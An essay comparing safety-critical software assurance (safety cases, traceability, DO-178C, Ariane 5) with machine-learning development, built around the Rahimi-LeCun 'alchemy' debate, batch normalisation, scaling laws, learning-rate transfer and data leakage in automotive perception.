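# Is machine-learning development alchemy? Process control and assurance in safety-critical systems

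## How safety assurance depends on the development process

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, damage the environment or cause some other catastrophe. Examples include flight controls, railway signalling, anti-lock brakes, ventilators and reactor shutdown systems. The best are very dependable. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

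Engineers' confidence in that figure comes partly from testing and partly from building these systems in written, checked steps. This makes a 2017 complaint about machine learning especially relevant here. Two researchers in the field, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, said it had become alchemy, meaning that it worked but its practitioners chose their methods by trial and error and explained them poorly. Such methods may be acceptable for recommending films, but whether they are acceptable for a braking system depends on what the development process contributes to safety.

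### Safety cases and integrity levels

Nothing is perfectly safe, so safety engineers count a system as safe once its risk, defined by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, falls below a level that society tolerates in that setting. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. In many industries, the developer sets out the grounds for that confidence in a safety case. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US aviation regulator, leaves the words "compelling, comprehensible and valid" out of a common definition because a document may purport to be a safety case and be none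 of those things.

A system's integrity level sets how rigorous its development must be, based on the harm a failure could cause. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. The National Academies suggest traffic lights as an example of the lowest and fly-by-wire flight controls as an example of the highest. DO-178C, the guidance that developers of airborne software follow, has its own scale, based on the worst effect that malfunctioning software could have on the aircraft. It runs from Level A, which has the most rigorous objectives, to Level E, which has none.

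### Random and systematic failure

No one can predict when a given unit will suffer a random hardware failure, such as a relay wearing out or a chip degrading until it stops working, but engineers can measure the failure rate over many units and design around it. If each of two units has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight, and the failures are independent, both will fail on about one flight in 100 million.

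A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or development, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the official vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, adds that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. Replacing the unit does not help, because the new one contains the same mistake. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. Systematic failures also lack a usable rate. According to a note in IEC 61508, quoted in the mailing-list discussion *Systematic and random error in systems*, statistics cannot accurately quantify them because the events that lead to them are too hard to predict.

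The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, showed that a backup unit does not protect against a software fault that both units share. Two identical units measured the rocket's attitude and movement, so that one could take over if the other broke. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a value related to horizontal velocity grew too large for a number conversion in that software, and the standby unit shut itself down. The active unit, which ran the same code and measured the same flight, shut down about 0.05 seconds later, according to a chronology hosted by Universität Bielefeld. The rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded.

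The specification had called for the shutdown. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced that requirement to a culture of addressing only random hardware failures, for which it makes sense to switch off a faulty unit and rely on its backup. The board preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best accepted methods can demonstrate that it is correct.

Rajaram (2020), writing for the chip maker Texas Instruments, explains that under IEC 61508 and its road-vehicle counterpart ISO 26262, manufacturers meet numerical targets for random hardware failures and manage systematic failures through rigorous development. They also test, but tests alone cannot support the highest reliability claims. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that demonstrating a rate of one critical failure per billion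 hours by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. A conventional safety case therefore draws on both process evidence about how people developed the system (reviews, traceability records, qualified tools) and product evidence about the finished system (tests, proofs, operating records).

### One requirement from hazard to test

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm goes down from the needs of the whole system, through increasingly detailed specifications, to code. The right arm goes back up through tests of single modules, then combined modules, then the whole system. At each level, testers compare the results with the specification at the same level on the left arm.

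Take an invented and much simplified aviation example. An aircraft has thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards to slow it after landing.

1. Hazard: a reverser deploys in flight and the crew lose control. The safety assessment puts the software at Level A.
2. System safety requirement: the reversers stay stowed unless the aircraft is on the ground.
3. Software requirement: the controller sends the deploy command only after the sensors on both main wheels have reported load for 0.2 seconds.
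4. Code: a few lines read the two sensors, run a timer and send or withhold the command.
5. Test: the tester simulates load on the left wheel and none on the right. The expected result, fixed beforehand, is no command.

A real project has more steps. Between the third and fourth items, developers following DO-178C also define a software architecture and, at Level C and above, write low-level requirements.

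Traceability is the record that links every item to the ones above and below it. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for medical-device software, describes checks in both directions. Developers can find omissions by following the links down from each requirement. For example, they may discover that no code implements the 0.2-second delay, or that no test checks it. Following the links up from the code reveals additions, such as a maintenance command that lets a technician open the reversers from a laptop and that no requirement mentions. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "innocuity" for the corresponding duty to show that anything in the implementation that does not derive from the requirements can do no unacceptable harm.

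A project can trace every requirement to code and tests and still be unsafe because a requirement is wrong. Suppose the thrust reversers must stay shut unless both wheels register load. On a wet runway, in a crosswind, the aircraft touches down so lightly that one wheel registers none, and the reversers stay shut when the pilots need them. The code matches the requirement and the test passes. Independent review is useful here because only a person who knows how aircraft land, and who did not write the requirement, is likely to object. The FDA regards self-validation as extremely difficult and recommends evaluators who took no part in the design; otherwise a programmer who misread "both wheels" as "either wheel" may well write a test with the same mistake. Ariane 5 shows that both traceability and review can fail. The inquiry board praised the programme's documents as complete and traceable,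 yet the partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. As a result, no requirement led to the test that would have exposed the fault, and the reviewers did not notice.

DO-178C does not explain how these activities justify confidence in the software, so Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the reasoning. In their reconstruction, the argument at Level D, the lowest level with any objectives, is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety because its high-level requirements properly refine those of the system and the executable code satisfies those high-level requirements. A second argument, about whether to trust the evidence for the first, rests entirely on process: planning, checks on the verification itself, configuration management (control over which version of everything is current), quality assurance and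 liaison with the certifying authority. At Levels B and A, it also covers independence.

The reconstruction showed that conventional assurance, like machine-learning development, includes some unexplained practice. In many places, neither DO-178C nor its supporting documents explain why meeting a set of objectives is enough, and Holloway and Graydon could only write that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the safety record of commercial aircraft as justification. This is a strong justification for the method as a whole, but it cannot show which objectives contribute to safety.

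### What process control means for software

In a factory, process control limits variation between units. A plant that makes brake discs measures their thickness and adjusts its machines so that the ten-thousandth disc is close to the first. FDA observes that making thousands of software copies that work exactly like the original is easy, and that the hard part is getting the original to meet its specifications. Software developers therefore need to control how they make that one design.

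Process control in this sense is the ability to state, repeat, trace and justify each development step and to predict its result within known limits. The makers of the reverser software can state how they turn requirements into code. They can repeat the build because they have archived the source and recorded the compiler and its settings. They can trace the delay to a requirement and, ideally, justify its length of 0.2 seconds with data on how the sensors behave at touchdown. They can predict that lengthening the delay from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds will postpone deployment by a further 0.3 seconds and should change nothing else, and they check this by rerunning the old tests.

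The Ariane developers found seven variables whose conversion might fail and protected four. The inquiry board found no reference in the source code to the reasons for leaving the other three unprotected, and outside reviewers missed the assumption behind that choice because there was so much documentation.

FDA holds that software needs more control because it is easy to change, though managers tend to conclude that it needs less. The agency analysed 3,140 medical-device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software failures. Of those, it attributed 192 to defects introduced when developers changed the software after its first release. The figures are old, but the guidance built on them still applies, except for its section on production and quality-system software, which a newer FDA document replaces.

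### Training a network and writing rules

Suppose a carmaker wants software that finds pedestrians in camera images. Nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so the developers collect many images, have people label the pedestrians in them, and train a neural network on the labeled images.

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. What it does with an image depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies by, and these usually start out random. The training program runs a batch of images through the network, compares the answers with the labels and computes the loss, a single number that grows with the errors. Calculus then gives a slope for every weight, which indicates how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The program moves each weight a small step the other way:

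new weight = old weight − step size × slope

It repeats this with the next batch, many thousands of times. Finally, the developers measure performance on held-out data, images that they kept out of training. Training, rather than a person, sets the final values of a large network's millions or billions of weights. People choose the training recipe, which is everything that determines the run: data, labels, architecture, settings, code, hardware and the random seed that fixes the starting weights.

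The National Academies caution that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and that even a network that makes no errors on its training images may make errors on new ones. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes training as a heuristic search that can get stuck on a mediocre solution. Other data-based AI systems learn by trial and error, often in a simulator, using rewards instead of labels.

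Knowledge-based AI is built from knowledge that people can write down. To build an expert system that advises the operators of a chemical plant, a developer interviews experienced staff and records rules such as "if the pressure is above 12 bar and the relief valve is shut, suspect a blockage" and "if you suspect a blockage, advise shutdown". A general-purpose program called an inference engine applies the rules to the current readings and uses one rule's conclusion as input to another. An operator who doubts the advice to shut down can look up the two rules behind it and ask whoever wrote them to justify them.

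### The links that training removes

The chain for the pedestrian detector starts like the one for the thrust reverser, with a hazard (the car hits someone) and a system safety requirement (it must brake in time). The problems start at the software requirement. Developers can write "detect every pedestrian within 60 metres", but that sentence does not define a pedestrian in a way a programmer could implement, and in ordinary training it is not used in the computation. Labelled examples take the place of the detailed specification. Rueß and Burton compare them to points through which the training procedure has to fit a function, and nobody has specified what the function does between those points.

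The link from requirement to code has no direct counterpart in a trained network. The training program and the program that runs the finished network are ordinary software, which developers can trace to requirements in the usual way. But the behaviour that matters depends on the weights, and engineers cannot identify which weights detect, say, people in wheelchairs. Nor can they work back from the weights to list what the network has learned that nobody asked for. Independent reviewers can still examine the labels, training code and test results, but according to the National Academies they cannot inspect the network's internals for gaps and errors. Bloomfield and Rushby see this as the decisive break with traditional assurance, which needs reasons for correct behaviour that people can articulate and verify.

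A neural network can still be tested, because every labelled image comes with an expected result, but the testing is weaker than for conventional software. Conventional testers also measure how much of the program their tests have run, and treat any code that never ran as a warning. In a typical network, a single image triggers almost every multiplication, so this measure is near its maximum after one test and provides very little information.

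The effects of a change are also harder to contain in a neural network than in conventional code. An engineer who alters one line of the reverser code can work out which functions depend on it. But retraining a network after adding images of wheelchair users to the training data may change every weight, and comparing the old and new weights will not show what else the network now does differently.

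A network's mistakes are systematic rather than random, so every car with the same weights will miss the same pedestrian when given the same image. The error rate on held-out data measures how often one set of images triggered the network's faults, and another set may give a different rate. It is therefore not equivalent to the failure rate of a relay, which describes random failures, even though the two figures look alike.

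Experts disagree somewhat about how much established safety practice carries over to machine learning. McDermid and colleagues hold that established safety principles still apply to autonomous systems, but that existing methods need supplementing or revising. The National Academies are more pessimistic. They conclude that the large body of knowledge on guarding software against systematic failure is not generally compatible with machine learning, because machine learning is not "specification driven". The two positions are closer than they sound. Hazard analysis, integrity levels and the search for single points of failure apply to a car whether or not it uses machine learning. The methods that do not transfer are mostly those used between the software requirement and the code, which assume that somebody wrote the behaviour down.

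## The charge that machine learning is alchemy, and the replies to it

When nobody has written down how a network should behave, confidence in it depends heavily on what its developers know about training. Rahimi and Recht complained that developers know too little. Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, made the complaint in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He was accepting a "test of time" award that he and Recht, of the University of California, Berkeley, had won for an earlier paper, according to *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory.

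"Alchemy worked," Rahimi wrote in a blog version that Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes. Alchemists invented metallurgy, dyeing techniques and glass-making processes, though they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi objected to using such methods everywhere. For photo-sharing services, he thought "alchemy is fine". But engineers were by then building systems that govern health care and civil debate, and he wanted those to rest on "rigorous, reliable, verifiable knowledge".

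The word covers three separate complaints:

- Standard methods lack explanations. They work, and nobody can show why.
- Practitioners choose among methods by trying them, because they have no rigorous criteria for preferring one design to another.
- The skill is hard to pass on, since much of it consists of habits that experienced people have picked up and cannot fully put into words.

The charge of alchemy can mean that a method is unexplained, that it was found by trial and error, or that it depends on skill nobody can write down. One of these can be true without the others. A baker can teach a reliable bread recipe without knowing any chemistry, and an aircraft designer who understands lift still tries several wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Each problem also affects process control differently. Developers cannot justify a step that relies on an unexplained method. Trial and error may be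 tolerable if they record the trials and can predict how the chosen design will behave outside the conditions tested. If a step depends on skill that nobody can write down, developers cannot specify the step.

Hutson's 2018 news report in *Science*, *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, distinguishes the alchemy charge from the field's reproducibility problem, in which researchers fail to replicate one another's results. The charge also differs from the worry that a trained network is a black box. Rahimi told Hutson that he was talking about "an entire field that's become a black box".

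### Gradient descent on a two-layer linear network

One of the speech's two technical examples concerned gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights described earlier. Rahimi used about the simplest network with more than one layer. It multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn, with no non-linear step between them, and is trained to reproduce the effect of a fixed matrix A. Setting one weight matrix to A and the other to the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, solves the problem exactly. Gradient descent made fast progress at first but stalled before reaching an exact solution.

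The problem is A's condition number, the most that a matrix stretches any input divided by the least. If a matrix stretches inputs by at most a factor of 10 and at least a factor of 0.1, its condition number is 100. Rahimi's matrix had a condition number of 10^20.

A short calculation shows why this slows training. Consider a single direction, which A stretches by a factor s. Let u be the factor by which the network currently stretches it, the product of one weight from each layer. If the two weights are equal and the steps are very small, gradient descent changes u at this rate:

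rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

From a small start, u therefore grows roughly exponentially at a rate of 2s, so the time it needs is roughly proportional to 1/s. If training takes one second to learn the strongest direction, it needs around 100 seconds for a direction a hundred times weaker and about 3 trillion years for one 10^20 times weaker. Someone who watches only the loss sees it fall sharply and then flatten, and may conclude that training has finished.

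This stall has an explanation, and part of it was published before the speech. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, credit Saxe and colleagues with showing in 2014, under simplifying assumptions, that such networks learn their directions one after another, strongest first. The example is also extreme. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so a computer can hardly tell a matrix with a condition number of 10^20 from one that wipes out a direction completely. Rahimi showed that the field's basic tool can fail on an easy problem without any warning, but one contrived matrix is little evidence of how often it does so on real networks.

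### Batch normalisation

The other example was batch normalisation, a component that most deep networks contained by 2018. As a batch of training images passes through the network, each unit produces one value per image. Batch normalisation recentres and rescales those values before the next layer receives them:

normalised value = (value − batch mean) ÷ batch standard deviation

The network then usually scales and shifts the result by two other numbers that it learns. Networks with this component train faster and more stably.

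Ioffe and Szegedy, who invented batch normalisation, argued that it helps by reducing internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as the weights of earlier layers change. Each layer has to keep adapting to this shift. Rahimi's point was that the explanation caught on with little evidence. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) notes that the original paper gave no precise formal definition of internal covariate shift, which makes the claim hard to falsify.

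Within six months of the speech, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the claim that batch normalisation works by stabilising the distributions of layers' inputs, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained a standard image network on a collection of small photographs, with and without batch normalisation. The normalised network learned much better, but the distributions of its layers' inputs were only marginally more stable. They then added random noise to the normalised values, changing the noise's average and spread at every training step so that each layer's inputs shifted sharply. The network still trained almost as well as it had without the noise, and better than the network without batch normalisation. When they added the same amount of noise to the network without batch normalisation, it failed to train.

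Because "shift" might have meant something broader than a change in averages and spreads, the team also computed the slope for each layer before and after updating the layers beneath it, and treated the difference as the shift. Networks with batch normalisation showed as much shift as those without it, or more. In a 25-layer linear network, the plain version had almost no shift. In the normalised version the two slopes were nearly unrelated, yet it trained far better.

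Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. The slope then changes less over a short distance, so training can safely take larger steps. By one measure, slopes in the normalised network were close to 100 times more predictable, especially early in training. The team also proved a version of the claim under certain conditions. Other ways of normalising gave similar smoothness and performance, even though the inputs shifted more than they did without normalisation. This result counts against the old explanation and fits the new one, though the experiments covered only a few small networks.

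For about three years, engineers relied on batch normalization for a reason that was probably wrong, and their networks still trained well. A safety case that justified its use by the reduction in internal covariate shift would probably have contained a false statement, and good test results would not have exposed it.

### LeCun's reply and Rahimi's rejoinder

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, had replied by 12 December, when Synced (2017) reported the dispute. *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. LeCun wrote that understanding is good, but so is inventing new methods, and that in the history of technology the invention almost always comes first. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He argued that theorists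 prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He compared complaining that theory lags behind practice to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot.

He also thought the attitude was dangerous because it had already done harm. Neural network training was not guaranteed to converge, and by his account researchers neglected networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with better proofs, despite ample evidence that networks worked. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. He listed "1957-style random feature methods" among those that had benefited, a dig at the award-winning paper, which was about random features.

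LeCun had replied as though Rahimi were demanding theory. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi denied this, writing that mathematics for its own sake would not help and that the problem was "one of pedagogy". He argued that researchers discuss entire models rather than small building blocks, so the work looks like magic to a newcomer. He thought LeCun had probably become good at it by running more experiments than almost anyone else. Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important because they speed the field up. By rigour, he meant "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let other people catch up.

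This narrows the disagreement a good deal. Both men wanted better understanding, and both valued people who build things that work before anyone can explain them. LeCun's history answers the complaint that methods lack explanations, but not the complaint that skill is hard to pass on. The second complaint matters in safety work because an independent reviewer must be able to judge a choice without having spent ten years acquiring the same instincts. The Windows on Theory post also defends looking under the street light, because someone who wants to understand the terrain, rather than find the keys, may sensibly begin where it is brightest and work outwards.

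*AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (2018), Awesome Capital's reproduction of Hutson's report, adds evidence of trial and error. François Chollet, then at Google, said that researchers adopt pet methods for setting the learning rate (the step size in training) without understanding why one works better than another. Other researchers had removed most of the complexity from a leading translation program and found that it translated better. Ferenc Huszár, then at Twitter, described the opposite case, in which the core of an algorithm is flawed and its good results come entirely from the added tricks.

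In a 2018 paper, Rahimi and his collaborators proposed that researchers run ablation studies, which remove parts of a system one at a time to find out what each contributes. They also recommended breaking results down, so that an improvement in one area cannot hide a loss in another. Finally, they wanted researchers to test under many settings and report all the results, not only the best. Recht recommended small "toy problems" of the kind physicists use. Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind blamed incentives, since a paper that beat a benchmark was more likely to be published than one that explained something.

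None of these remedies requires a theory of deep learning, and all would leave records that an assessor could use. But ablation can show that a part matters in the systems tested without showing why, so it gives weak grounds for expecting the part to matter in the next system. "It's not alchemy, it's engineering," LeCun told Hutson. "Engineering is messy." He worried that too much effort spent on understanding would slow innovation.

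### What the steam engine shows about deployment

LeCun's list is hard to fault as a history of invention, but the people who worked next to early steam engines bore the risks of machines that their builders did not fully understand. In 1803 one of Richard Trevithick's high-pressure boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed four men, 21 years before Sadi Carnot published his theory of how engines turn heat into work. That history supports building steam engines before the theory existed, but it does not settle whether anyone should have put them in crowded factories.

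The history of boilers doesn't fully support Rahimi's argument either. In 1865, when thermodynamics was well established, the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* burst on the Mississippi and more than a thousand people died. Thermodynamics explains how much work an engine can get from heat, but it does little to prevent a badly repaired boiler plate from failing. Making boilers safer required safety valves, construction rules, regular inspection and knowledge of the metal's strength. So a technology can become much safer without a complete theory, provided that people understand how it fails and control how they make it.

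An inspector can also fill a boiler with water and pump it to well above its working pressure. If it holds, that is good evidence that it will hold at lower pressures, because pressure is the main cause of bursting and the risk reliably rises with it. Testers of a pedestrian detector have no comparable variable to increase, because a network that recognises a person in fog may still miss the same person in sunshine.

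Rahimi mentioned health care, but he was not writing about braking systems or reactors. Safety engineers raise related objections in their own terms. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), on software assurance in the age of AI, cites Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. Safety engineers do not seem to have adopted the word "alchemy", so applying it to safety-critical development is an inference from machine-learning researchers' findings.

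### Scaling laws

The field has become more predictable in some respects since Rahimi and Recht described it in 2017, but theorists have not withdrawn the charge. Simon and colleagues, who predict a coming theory in their title, write that training and applying large models "remains more alchemy than science". In their judgement, people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error.

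The best-known advance is the scaling law, a formula that relates a network's loss to its size, its data or the computation spent on it. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, write it for width, the number of units in a layer:

L(n) = L∞ + A × n^(−α)

Here L(n) is the lowest loss that a network of width n can reach, and L∞ is a floor that the loss can't go below at any width. A sets how far above the floor small networks are, and α sets how quickly the gap shrinks as width grows. Developers find the three constants by training several small networks and fitting the curve to their losses.

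Suppose the fit gives a floor of 2.0 and an α of 0.3. Each tenfold increase in width then roughly halves the gap between the loss and the floor, because 10^0.3 is about 2. If the loss is 2.4 at width 1,000, the developers can forecast a loss of 2.2 at width 10,000 before training the larger network. Process control requires this kind of prediction of a development step's result.

Such laws give predictions without much explanation. Simon and colleagues compare them to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists found by observation and explained later. Nobody can yet reliably calculate α in advance from the data and the design across realistic settings, so developers have to measure it, and may have to measure it again if they change the design.

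A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, scales smoothly, but most users care more about whether the model can answer questions or write code. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that, more often than not, performance on such tasks followed no predictable scaling law. Sometimes it rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no trend. A law that held in one experimental setup could fail in another, so investigators need to check it in their own. The data came from only two earlier projects, and better measurement may yet make performance more predictable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Lourie and colleagues in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

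*Small-Scale Experiments* also reports a more encouraging finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss does correspond to ability, even across different designs, as long as the training data stay the same. That condition is a problem for safety work, because developers who discover that their detector misses wheelchair users will probably add images of wheelchair users to the training data. If the finding carries over from language to vision, the old relation between loss and ability may no longer hold once they do.

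### Carrying settings from small networks to large ones

Chollet's complaint about learning rates has been partly answered. Trying many learning rates on a very large network takes too much compute, so developers would like to find the best one on a small network and reuse it on the large one. This fails with ordinary settings because the best learning rate changes with the network's width.

A unit in a hidden layer adds up contributions from every unit in the layer before it. If the earlier layer becomes 100 times wider, and every weight moves by the same amount in a direction that reinforces the others, the sum moves 100 times as far. For the kind of optimiser that most language-model developers use, the Maximal Update Parametrization (μP) compensates by dividing the learning rate of hidden layers by their width. It also adjusts some other layers and the random starting weights. The best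 base learning rate then stays roughly constant as the network grows.

*σTransfer* (2026) recounts the original demonstration, in which Yang and colleagues tuned settings on a network with 40 million weights and used them to train a language model with 6.7 billion. The search took about 7% as much compute as one full training run. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that many language models with published recipes have since used variants of μP.

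The explanation for μP has held up less well than the method itself. It assumes that weight changes keep lining up with a layer's inputs, as in the calculation above. Kosson and colleagues measured this while training language models and found that it holds only briefly at the start. After that, wide and narrow networks need weight changes of the same relative size, whereas μP prescribes smaller ones for the wide network. The method still works because a particular form of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, gradually cancels μP's adjustment. The researchers reproduced most of μP's practical benefit by changing the warmup, in which the learning rate rises from a low value at the start of training.

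Kalra and Barkeshli reached a different answer by identifying four differences between μP and a standard scheme and testing all 16 combinations. Nearly all of the benefit came from one difference, a higher learning rate for the embedding layer, which turns each piece of text into numbers. With that change alone, the standard scheme transferred learning rates about as well as μP.

These findings do not flatly contradict each other. Kalra and Barkeshli asked what μP adds to their standard scheme, which already divides the hidden layers' learning rate by width. Kosson and colleagues asked whether that division works for the reason given. Together, though, they seriously weaken the original account, much as Santurkar and colleagues weakened the original account of batch normalisation. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that transfer works, but for networks without non-linear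 steps. Transfer can also fail, and *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) reports a clear instability in large networks trained with a transferred learning rate.

A developer can therefore justify a transferred learning rate by its repeated success on similar networks, but should be wary of justifying it by the theory. Still, the way researchers now argue about the theory is progress, because testing 16 combinations to see which change matters is the kind of ablation study Rahimi asked for.

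### What theory can explain about training

In a few places the theory goes deeper. For a bowl-shaped loss ½hx², where h measures its curvature, the slope at x is hx, so one step with learning rate η moves x to (1 − ηh)x. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and the distance from the bottom grows without limit. One might expect training to break down once a network's loss curves that sharply.

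Simon and colleagues report that when training uses all of the data at every step, the curvature instead usually rises until it is near 2/η and then hovers there. Researchers can now explain the hovering. Once the weights start to overshoot, they oscillate, and the oscillation pushes them towards a less sharply curved region, which reduces the oscillation. Equations built on this idea closely predict the path of the weights in realistic networks. Researchers have yet to explain why the curvature rises in such networks, or to give a full account of training on small batches with the optimisers that developers of large models prefer.

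This is the kind of explanation Rahimi wanted, progressing from a simple case to a measurement on a real network. But it explains how training proceeds, not which images the finished network will misread. Simon and colleagues state that the emerging theory describes coarse, aggregate quantities and aims for accurate predictions of average behaviour rather than rigorous worst-case bounds.

### Average error and rare dangerous errors

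This preference is a problem for safety. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) holds that worst-case performance matters more than average performance in safety-critical systems. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, had already distinguished applications where minimising average error is enough from those where safety requires more.

Suppose a pedestrian detector makes 1,000 errors on 100,000 held-out images. Twenty of the images (0.02%) show wheelchair users, and it misses all of them. The developers forecast that a larger network will make 500 errors, and when they train it, it makes exactly 500. The forecast is correct whether the new network recognises all 20 wheelchair users or still misses every one, because it covers only the total number of errors.

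One way to find rare errors is to work them out from a network's weights instead of waiting for a test to trigger them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried this on networks small enough to study completely. Its *AlgZoo* collection contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The ones ARC has studied longest are meant to find the second-largest number in a list.

ARC's smallest example is a network with 10 weights that handles lists of two numbers. From the weights, the researchers worked out that it goes wrong only in a thin wedge of cases where the two numbers are almost equal. The wedge's size implies an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, whereas an estimate that precise would have taken tens of thousands of random tests. If anyone could do this for a braking system, they could support reliability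 claims that testing alone cannot.

The method becomes difficult at only a few hundred weights. ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights, which is right 98.5% of the time, and its researchers used what they learned to build by hand a version that is right 99.99% of the time. The next network they spent substantial effort on has 432 weights and handles lists of ten numbers. They found units in it that track the largest number so far, but most of the other units are too densely connected to untangle. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as random testing does.

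## Where trial and error enters the making of a model

A pedestrian detector has millions of weights, so its developers cannot calculate its errors from them as ARC did with its network of ten. They build candidates, test them and keep what works at almost every step, from collecting images to fitting the finished network onto the car's computer. An assessor could check the reasons for some of these choices. Others rest on habit, and sometimes the team does not know it has made a choice.

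### Deciding what the images contain

The carmaker first decides where, when and in what weather to drive its camera cars. The operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and users that the system has to handle, should determine this, but engineers struggle to turn that domain into quantities. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on critical applications of machine learning, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. One recalled an instruction to collect data under varying weather conditions and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Six of the ten reported a lack of requirements for variety or of criteria for when a dataset is complete.

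Without such criteria, developers find out what data they need by "experience and experimentation", as Heyn and colleagues put it. Suppose the detector often misses people under umbrellas. The team adds 3,000 umbrella images and retrains the detector, and it misses fewer of them. The repair is sensible, but nobody can say why 3,000 was the right number, and the team only looked for umbrellas because its test images happened to include some. If the camera cars drive mostly in office hours, both the training and the test images will contain few children after dark, and no experiment on those images will reveal the gap. The interviewees also described selecting data by "grown habits", which nobody has properly documented. Ten interviews cannot show how common this is, but a developer would be unable to state or justify such a step to an assessor.

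Next, people draw boxes around the pedestrians. Someone has to decide whether a box should go around a man pushing a bicycle, a reflection in a shop window, or a woman with only her legs visible beneath a parked van. Written instructions justify the choice if they cover the case. Otherwise, each labeller decides, and two labelling contractors may decide differently.

The people who label the training images usually label the test images too, so a labelling mistake can go completely undetected. If they skip half-hidden pedestrians throughout, a detector that finds those pedestrians scores worse than one that ignores them, because each correct detection counts as a false alarm.

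### Splitting the images, and data leakage

The team then sets some images aside as held-out data for testing the network. A camera records many frames a second, and successive frames are almost identical, so a random split can put one frame in the training data and the next in the test data. The network can then do well on the test by memorising its training images. This is called data leakage, which means that information about the test data reaches the model during training and makes the score too high.

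Engineers at carmakers are aware that they make this mistake. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one manufacturer. One had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Another found that the data included drives along the same road in opposite directions, which look different as images but show the same place. All six participants who build models or prepare data had encountered leakage in industry, at university or in their own projects. Those who encountered it in industry said that colleagues caught it in a feasibility study or pilot, well before production.

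Engineers often noticed data leakage because of a suspiciously good result, such as a high score on a kind of scene for which the team had little data. Some also compare images for similarity, or use GPS positions to keep each area on one side of the training-test split. But Babu and colleagues conclude that prevention depends on experience rather than formal policy. The design and verification engineers said they had never encountered leakage in their own work. There were only four of them, but a conventional process relies on verification engineers to catch developers' mistakes.

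Leakage can also persist for years in data used by a whole field. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined networks that map the road around a car from its cameras and other sensors. Researchers commonly tested them on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 drives around Boston and Singapore. The dataset's creators had separated training drives from test drives by time, which suits the detection of moving vehicles. But roads do not move, and the drives covered only about 5 square kilometres. About 85% of the test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample, so a network could recognise the place and reproduce the map it had memorised.

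When the researchers separated the data by location instead, some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, out of a maximum of 100. Some conclusions about design also changed. For example, the choice of technique for turning a camera view into a view from above mattered less, or differently, than earlier comparisons had suggested. Pedestrians move, so the pedestrian detector is less exposed to this fault, but the case still shows that a flawed test can lead engineers to choose the wrong design as well as report the wrong score.

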